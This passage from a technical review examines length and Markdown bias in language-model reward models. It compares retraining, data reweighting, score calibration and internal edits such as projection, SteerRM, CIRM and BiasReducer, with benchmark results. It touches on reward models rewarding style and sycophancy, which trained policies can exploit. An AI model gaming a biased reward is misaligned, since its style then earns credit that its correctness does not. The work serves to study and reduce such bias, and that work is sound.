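| Scalar, Qwen2.5-7B | OffsetBias | 29.6 | 77.4 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5-7B | bias-aware | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 71.3 |
| Scalar, Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Scalar, Llama-3.1-8B | OffsetBias | 27.7 | 78.4 | 63.5 | 67.0 |
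| Scalar, Llama-3.1-8B | bias-aware | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 70.1 |

Bias-aware training roughly halved the rate for the critic and cut it by about two-thirds for the scalar models. Most of the improvement came from the new examples, since the contrastive loss alone lowered the Qwen scalar model's rate only from 33.3% to 30.4%. On general tests of judges, the scalar models improved slightly on RM-Bench but lost 3 to 4 points on JudgeBench.

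The accuracy columns suggest an overcorrection. All three retrained judges were 5 to 7 points more accurate after the injection than before it. For most of these biases, the injection adds the feature to the worse response, and a judge that ignored the feature would be about equally accurate on both versions. These judges seem to have learned to treat the features as evidence against a response, a pattern their training examples shared. The bias sensitivity rate does not detect bias in this direction. Adding the same features to the better response would test for it directly.

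Adding more bias-aware data did not help much. When Zhou and colleagues raised the ratio of bias-aware to ordinary data from 1:4 to 1:1, the critic's rate rose from 10.8% to 11.9%, and its RewardBench score fell from 79.7% to 75.2%.

### Better data on a large scale

Skywork-Reward-V2 uses people and machines to select 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, but does not correct for any specific feature. The selected set is hundreds of times the size of the original Skywork collection. Wang, Donoway and Murfet describe this kind of curation as the usual practice in industry.

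| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Easy minus Hard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 23.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

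The last model, trained on the 40-million-pair set, has almost no gap between Easy and Hard. But the results vary widely within the series, so good data doesn't guarantee a small gap. Models with higher Normal accuracy have smaller gaps, so part of the improvement may come from better judgment of content.

As described earlier, the models trained on curated data are still biased towards formatting on JudgeBiasBench and against padded mathematics solutions. Few developers can afford data on this scale.

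### Patterning: reweighting the data already collected

Patterning, the method of Wang, Donoway and Murfet, collects no new pairs. It estimates how each existing pair affects the bias, then retrains the model with more weight on some pairs and less on others:

1. They trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from the original Skywork collection.
2. They sampled 400 slightly different versions of the trained model, all of which still fitted the training data fairly well.
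3. Across these versions, they measured whether a lower loss on a given training pair went with a higher or lower loss on RM-Bench Easy, Normal and Hard.
4. They set a target of worse performance on Easy and better performance on Hard, and calculated the smallest changes in the pairs' weights that should produce it.
5. They retrained the model from the start with these weights.

The third step uses a covariance:

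effect of pair j on a split = −Cov( loss on the split, loss on pair j − average training loss )

If the versions that fit a pair unusually well tend to do badly on Hard, the effect is positive, meaning that more weight on the pair should raise the loss on Hard. Patterning then tends to give the pair less weight. The new training loss is a weighted average:

loss = Σ wⱼ × lossⱼ / Σ wⱼ

About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the absolute value of the weight.

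Average Hard accuracy over five training runs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, fell by 1.4. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 to 17 points, so style influenced the model less. But the overall average barely moved, so the model had not become better at recognising correct answers.

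In chat, the gap almost disappeared, with accuracy at 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard. Normal accuracy was higher, at 74.3%, which suggests that style still influenced the verdicts. The model may have favoured the richer style on some prompts and the plainer style on others, so that the two effects cancelled out in the averages.

#### A side effect and its cause

Reweighting also made the model worse at judging responses to harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, but its easy accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

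The researchers traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. Patterning had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the fall on Easy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the overall gain on Hard remained.

A more detailed target, with separate goals for five kinds of prompt, largely avoided the problem. Hard accuracy rose to 52.6% and the overall average rose by 1.7 points, but RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

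The original target seems to have worked mainly on length. Pairs in which the chosen response was longer tended to get less weight (correlation −0.23). The weights correlated less strongly with lists and headings, and barely at all among pairs of similar length. But length doesn't explain the whole effect. In a single run with weights based only on length, Easy accuracy fell to 46.3%, Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points, though the researchers had not tuned this version.

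#### Transfer and cost

The weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B also worked on other Gemma 2 models, but had little effect on Llama.

| Base model | Easy, before and after (%) | Hard, before and after (%) | RewardBench 2, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8 / 68.1 | 41.5 / 57.6 | 71.5 / 68.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 / 73.6 | 42.4 / 56.6 | 77.4 / 76.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7 / 71.7 | 44.3 / 57.9 | 79.4 / 77.2 |
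| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 / 84.2 | 46.6 / 49.4 | 77.9 / 77.3 |

Transfer matters because the measurements took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target then requires full retraining. A developer could measure the effects once on a medium-sized model and reuse the weights within the same family.

The researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to test the result, so the gain on Hard may partly reflect a fit to that benchmark. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check on general accuracy, although they consulted it when choosing the target. It also doesn't isolate formatting. Testing on pairs of responses that differ only in bold or lists would show whether patterning reduces format bias as well as length bias.

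## Can the bias be removed from a finished reward model?

Developers can correct a reward model's scores or edit its network without retraining it. Several such methods reduce the bias with little downside, but choosing how much to correct is hard. In one test, correcting the scores for length turned a reward model's preference for richer style into a preference for plainer style, while a gentler edit changed almost nothing.

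### Correcting the score

The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for every character in the response:

corrected score = r(x, y) − α × (length of y)

With α = 0.001, the value that Dong and colleagues used, an extra 1,000 characters lower a response's score by one point. This penalty is heavy if a reward model's scores usually differ by one point, but negligible if they differ by fifty. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, found that it did nothing for the scalar model Eurus-RM-7B or for most implicit rewards, whose scores are usually much larger.

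They proposed estimating the correction from the reward model's own scores. Their method assumes that each score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on some measurable feature c, such as length:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(c(y))

It also assumes that true quality is unrelated to c, that there are enough responses at every length, and that the bias changes gradually with length. If all this holds, long and short responses can differ in average score only because of the bias, so one can subtract the average:

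calibrated score = r(x, y) − r̂(c(y))

Here r̂(c) is the typical score of responses with a similar value of c. Suppose a response of 2,000 characters scores 3.0 and one of 800 characters scores 2.7. If responses of those lengths typically score 2.6 and 1.9, the calibrated scores are 0.4 and 0.8, so the shorter response now scores higher.

Huang and colleagues estimated r̂ using locally weighted regression. For each response, this method fits a straight line to the scores of responses with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then refits the lines with less weight on outliers. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on a single processor.

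Across 33 scalar models, regression raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points, compared with about 2.2 for the length penalty. The average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Neither result proves that the bias is gone. The correlation was bound to fall, because the researchers measured it on the same responses they used to fit the regression. Always picking the shorter response is right 60% of the time on RewardBench, so accuracy can rise because the corrected scores now favour short answers. When the researchers deliberately overcorrected, multiplying the correction by 1.4, the average gain rose slightly, to 3.1 points.

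#### Markdown and prompted judges

The same method works for any feature that a program can count. Huang and colleagues raised RewardBench scores by an average of 1.9 points by setting c to the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Formatted responses tend to be longer, so some of this gain may come from indirectly correcting for length. Comparing win rates on minimal pairs before and after calibration would show how much of the format bias the method removes.

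A judge that compares two responses doesn't give each a separate score to calibrate, but the probability p it assigns to the first response being better can be converted into a score gap, log(p / (1 − p)). The regression predicts this gap from the difference in length. For example, if GPT-4 gives the longer response a probability of 0.8, the gap is 1.39. If the regression predicts a gap of 0.5 for that difference in length, subtracting it leaves a calibrated gap of 0.89, which lowers the probability to 0.71.

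Huang and colleagues applied this to GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval. The resulting chatbot ranking's correlation with a Chatbot Arena ranking from February 2024 rose from 0.927 to 0.974, about the same as with AlpacaEval's own length control. Its correlation with a later Arena ranking that covered more chatbots rose only from 0.944 to 0.947.

### When calibration reverses the bias

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested the length penalty and the regression on RM-Bench. The table shows accuracy (%) for two scalar models and includes CIRM, the paper's own method, which edits neurons inside the network.

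| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard (points) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 38.6 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 22.8 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | −20.4 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 71.2 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 41.0 | 68.0 |
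| GRM-Gemma2-2B | length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 32.8 | 68.9 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 68.9 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 38.6 | 68.6 |

For GRM-Gemma2-2B, the regression removed nearly all of the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy and lowered Normal accuracy by only about a point. For FsfairX, the same procedure overcorrected, and the model now favours the plainer response. Its overall accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the reversal.

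One possible reason is that the regression pools responses to different prompts, although training with the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Suppose two answers to a request for a fact have 100 and 200 characters and score −2.0 and −1.9, while two answers to a request for an essay have 1,000 and 1,100 characters and score 2.0 and 2.1. Within each prompt, an extra 100 characters add 0.1 points. A regression line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.44 points per 100 characters, so after it is subtracted, the longer answer to each prompt scores 0.34 points lower than the shorter one. *One Bias After Another* makes the related point that a correction based on pooled responses may not work when a reward model chooses among answers to one prompt.

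#### Effects on trained policies

Shinoda and colleagues also used corrected scores to label responses, then trained policies on those labels with DPO. Before this training, Gemma-2-9B-it's answers to the MT-Bench questions contained an average of 14.8 bold markers. Training with uncorrected FsfairX scores raised the average to 18.6. Using regression to correct the scores for length alone prevented this increase, and the average was 14.2.

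Whether the answers improved depends on the measure. On AlpacaEval, the regression raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 55.3% to 60.6% but lowered its ordinary win rate, which tends to favour long answers, from 58.6% to 51.3%. Huang and colleagues trained the same policy with the same reward model and also found a higher length-controlled win rate. DPO lowered their policy's average score on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning from 63.7% to 58.9% with uncorrected scores, but only to 60.8% with the regression.

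### Projecting out a direction

A correction to the score depends on a feature that a program can measure. *One Bias After Another* instead uses the reward model's own representation of the feature, and removes it in four steps:

1. Collect examples with and without the feature, such as verbose and concise correct solutions to the same problems.
2. Run the reward model on each example and record the final hidden state.
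3. Subtract the average hidden state without the feature from the average with it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p.
4. When scoring a new response, remove the part of its hidden state h that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

The head then scores h′ instead of h. Because the head is linear, this is equivalent to leaving the hidden state alone and changing the head's weights u:

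u′ = u − (u · p) p

In the earlier two-weight example, formatting moved the hidden state by (0.6, 0.8), which added 1.2 points under the head (2, 0). Projection changes the head to (2, 0) − 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96). Formatting now adds 1.28 × 0.6 − 0.96 × 0.8 = 0 points, but the reward for correctness falls from 2 to 1.28 because the directions for correctness and formatting overlap. If the head had pointed exactly along the formatting direction, projection would have removed the whole score.

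The method corrects length bias in either direction. In the older DeBERTa model, which favours long responses, it reduced the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. In Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which penalises padded solutions, it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Fein and colleagues also compared projection with Huang and colleagues' regression in best-of-64 sampling on AlpacaEval prompts. Projection reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score within each prompt from 0.10 to 0.04 and did better than the regression. The researchers built a new direction from AlpacaEval responses for this test because the choice of examples matters for open-ended prompts.

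#### Biases that resist projection

Projection also reduced the reward models' bias against answers that express uncertainty and, in some of them, position bias. It didn't solve sycophancy, because projecting out a direction for agreement with the user couldn't lower the reward for agreeing with wrong suggestions without also lowering it for agreeing with right ones, or causing other harm. In the two-weight picture, the direction for agreement lies too close to a direction the head needs.

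Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular language models' writing styles as resistant to removal, because style is hard to separate from content. Their projections targeted length, uncertainty and position, not Markdown. Bold text and lists have visible markers, which suggests that the bias towards them might be as easy to remove as length bias. But formatting is also part of a language model's style, so some of the bias may be harder to isolate.

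### Switching off formatting features

SteerRM, the method of Sun and colleagues, edits the network at an earlier stage, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B have dictionaries of 131,072 features per layer, of which only about 34 to 50 are active at a time in the layers that SteerRM uses. One feature in layer 3, for example, responds to the double asterisks around bold text. The method has four steps:

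1. GPT-4.1 mini writes answers in Markdown and makes plain copies with the same words. The researchers used 500 such pairs.
2. For every feature, the researchers measure how much more active it is on the Markdown version, and how much that difference varies from pair to pair.
3. They rank the features by the average difference divided by its variability (after rescaling both) and select the top ten.
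4. When the reward model scores a response, they set those ten features to zero, rebuild the hidden state from the remaining features, and let the network continue from there.

The table shows RM-Bench results (%) for the six models whose uncorrected scores appeared earlier.

| Reward model | Easy, after | Normal, after | Hard, after | Easy minus Hard, before (points) | Easy minus Hard, after (points) |
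|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 | 58.0 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 87.1 | 75.1 | 50.1 | 46.9 | 37.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 41.6 | 27.4 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 81.1 | 71.2 | 54.9 | 40.3 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 81.3 | 71.8 | 54.4 | 34.5 | 26.9 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 73.0 | 61.0 | 30.2 | 17.3 |

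On average, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points, Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and Normal accuracy fell by 1.0. The gap shrank in every model without reversing, but about 70% of it remained. Some of the remainder is probably length bias, because one of the three Hard cells compares a concise correct answer with a detailed wrong one, and neither contains Markdown. Patterning, which requires retraining, removed about 60% of the gap in a different model.

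#### Do the features transfer?

Sun and colleagues also took the ten features they had selected for the Skywork model and switched them off in the other five models. This worked well in URM, which then scored 72.7% on Easy, 72.6% on Normal and 67.9% on Hard. In the Tulu model, Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% while Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, so the model now favoured plainer responses. Its Normal accuracy also fell by 10 points, which means the edit made it worse at judging content. Developers should therefore select features separately for each reward model, even when two models share a base.

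#### Is the sparse autoencoder necessary?

Sun and colleagues argue that it is, because a simpler edit failed. They took the average difference between the hidden states of Markdown and plain responses and subtracted it at each layer, which cut overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. But this edit subtracts the same vector from every response. Just before a linear head, that would lower both scores in a pair equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Projection removes a different amount from each response, depending on how far its hidden state extends along the direction, so the failure of subtraction is little evidence against projection.

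The autoencoder also changes scores by itself, because it rebuilds the hidden state imperfectly. With no features switched off, the average change was 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. Some of this change may be the same for both responses and cancel out. A control that rebuilt the hidden states but kept all the features would make the main results easier to interpret.

### Setting neurons to their medians

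CIRM works on individual neurons and doesn't require an autoencoder. Shinoda and colleagues took 500 examples from RewardBench and measured five features of each response: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of words that also appear in the prompt. They then calculated how strongly each neuron's activation at the last token correlated with each feature. For each feature, they selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations, using an automated search to choose how many to include.

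When the edited model scores a response, the selected neurons always take their median values, m*:

preference for A over B = σ( r(x, A, m*) − r(x, B, m*) )

The selected neurons have the same values for both responses, so a difference in length or formatting can't affect the score through them, though it still can through other neurons.

The researchers report that CIRM reduces bias without the trade-offs of the length penalty and the regression. On RM-Bench, it did avoid large losses in Easy accuracy, but it removed little bias. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy fell by only 2.4 points for GRM-Gemma2-2B and rose by 1.3 for FsfairX, whose Hard accuracy fell slightly. The search selected about 21,500 neurons in GRM-Gemma2-2B (1.7% of the total) but only 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085%), which may explain why FsfairX barely changed.

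On RewardBench pairs in which the better response was shorter, CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.93% to 78.02%. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 1,210 pairs, in which case FsfairX would have judged one more pair correctly. The regression raised accuracy on these pairs to 85.95% but lowered it by 1.7 points on pairs where the better response was longer. When FsfairX labelled training data, the response it preferred had more bold text in 67.1% of pairs. CIRM raised that share to 68.3%, while the length penalty, which doesn't target bold, lowered it to 59.3%.

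The paper's opening example is also weak evidence. FsfairX scored a false, heavily formatted explanation of autumn leaves at −3.0312 and a true, plain one at −3.0468. After the edit, the true one scored 0.0625 higher. The original gap of 0.0156 corresponds to a 50.4% preference, which is almost a tie. Developers often run language models in a number format called bfloat16, where 0.0156 is the smallest difference between scores of this size. Rounding alone could therefore have decided the original ranking.

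### Choosing the edit for each dataset

BiasReducer, from Liu, Miao and colleagues, changes only the reward model's linear head. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

1. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses. They reserve one feature for each attribute and train it to follow measured differences, such as word counts. For most attributes, they also use rewrites that add or remove the attribute.
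2. For each attribute, they find the direction C in which hidden states vary along with that feature.
3. They reduce the head's dependence on C by an adjustable amount λ:

u′ = u − λ × (u · C) / (C · C) × C

4. They choose the λ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points.
5. For a new dataset, they rank the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and how much its edit would change the scores. They then apply up to four edits. This step uses the new responses but not the labels.

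The edit multiplies the head's dependence on C by 1 − λ. Setting λ = 0.5 halves the dependence, λ = 1 removes it, which is the same as projection, and λ = 1.5 reverses it at half strength.

Across five scalar models, average accuracy rose by 8.3 points on RM-Bench Hard (from 52.5% to 60.8%), by 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict (from 32.8% to 50.8%) and by 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench (from 67.0% to 73.9%). For comparison, fine-tuning the same models with a version of *RRM* raised accuracy by between 4 and 5 points on each benchmark.

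Scores on all three benchmarks rise mainly when a model shifts away from the biased features, so they can't show whether a bias was removed or reversed. The paper reports no Easy or Normal accuracy, which would help show the difference. The edits themselves show signs of overcorrection. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B on Arena-StyleConflict, the method selected λ = 1.5 for length, enough to turn a preference for length along that direction into a penalty. People chose the shorter response in every pair of that test set, so the penalty helps there whether or not it suits other prompts.

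The 2-point limit restrains the edits somewhat. With λ fixed at 1 and no limit, the single-edit version raised one 8B model's Hard accuracy by 22.8 points, compared with 9.2 with the limit. A large gain on Hard is therefore easy to get if general accuracy doesn't matter.

It is also unclear whether each edit removes the attribute it is named after. For the same Qwen model, the method ranked sycophancy first on RM-Bench Hard, although that benchmark varies length and Markdown. On held-out data, the features' correlation with the attributes they represent averaged only 0.55, so the sycophancy edit may also affect style.

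The effects on trained policies were more clearly positive. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against a Mistral-based reward model with and without the edits, then had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the trained models' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | Quality (1 to 10) | Judged too wordy (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 4.24 | 53 | 274 |
| original reward model | 4.29 | 74 | 331 |
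| edited reward model | 4.53 | 58 | 285 |

A second policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gave answers of the same quality with both rewards, and its answers were again shorter with the edited reward. The researchers didn't count Markdown in the policies' answers, so these results concern wordiness more than formatting.

### Where the network represents formatting

Both studies that edited the network's internals found format-related signals mainly in its early layers. In SteerRM, most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3 of 32. Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9, because the autoencoders reconstructed later hidden states poorly. Shinoda and colleagues searched every layer of two reward models and also found most of the relevant neurons in the early layers.

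The early location of these features is unsurprising, since a network has to detect asterisks before they can affect its score. A reward model that detected bold text but scored it no differently from plain text could have the same early features, so they show where the network detects formatting but not where formatting starts to raise the score.

The transfer results suggest that reward models inherit their ability to detect Markdown from the base model, and that reward training determines how much Markdown affects the score. SteerRM's autoencoders were trained on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but still described the early layers of the reward models well, so reward training seems to have left these layers mostly unchanged. Yet switching off the same ten features had very different effects on URM and the Tulu model.

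### Which designs can use these methods?

| Method | What it requires | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | a numerical score | scalar, implicit |
| Calibration by regression | a score or a verdict probability | scalar, implicit, prompted judge |
| Projection | a final hidden state and a linear head | scalar |
| SteerRM | access to hidden states and a suitable sparse autoencoder | scalar, multi-head |
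| CIRM | access to individual neurons | scalar |
| BiasReducer | a linear head | scalar |

Projection should also work for multi-head models such as ArmoRM, because removing a direction from the shared hidden state removes it from every attribute score. BiasReducer would need a separate edit for each head, or for each prompt's combination of heads.

Huang and colleagues calibrated the implicit rewards of 46 DPO models for length, which raised their RewardBench scores by an average of 1.6 points. A cruder version, which subtracted a simple average over responses of similar length, cut the accuracy of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat from 71.5% to 49.9%. Calibration helps only when developers use a DPO model to score responses. The same network is also the policy, and correcting its scores afterwards doesn't change how it writes.

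Critics have the fewest options. Calibration works if a critic gives a probability for its verdict, but a critic that only writes text would have to judge each pair many times to provide one. SteerRM and CIRM could in principle edit a critic's hidden states, since a critic is also a neural network. But the edit might affect the critique as well as the verdict, and both methods have so far been tried only on models that output a score.

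Developers could also strip the Markdown from both responses before any reward model scores them, without needing access to the model's internals. This would stop the symbols from affecting the score, but differences in length or wording could still affect it. It would also hide formatting the user had asked for.
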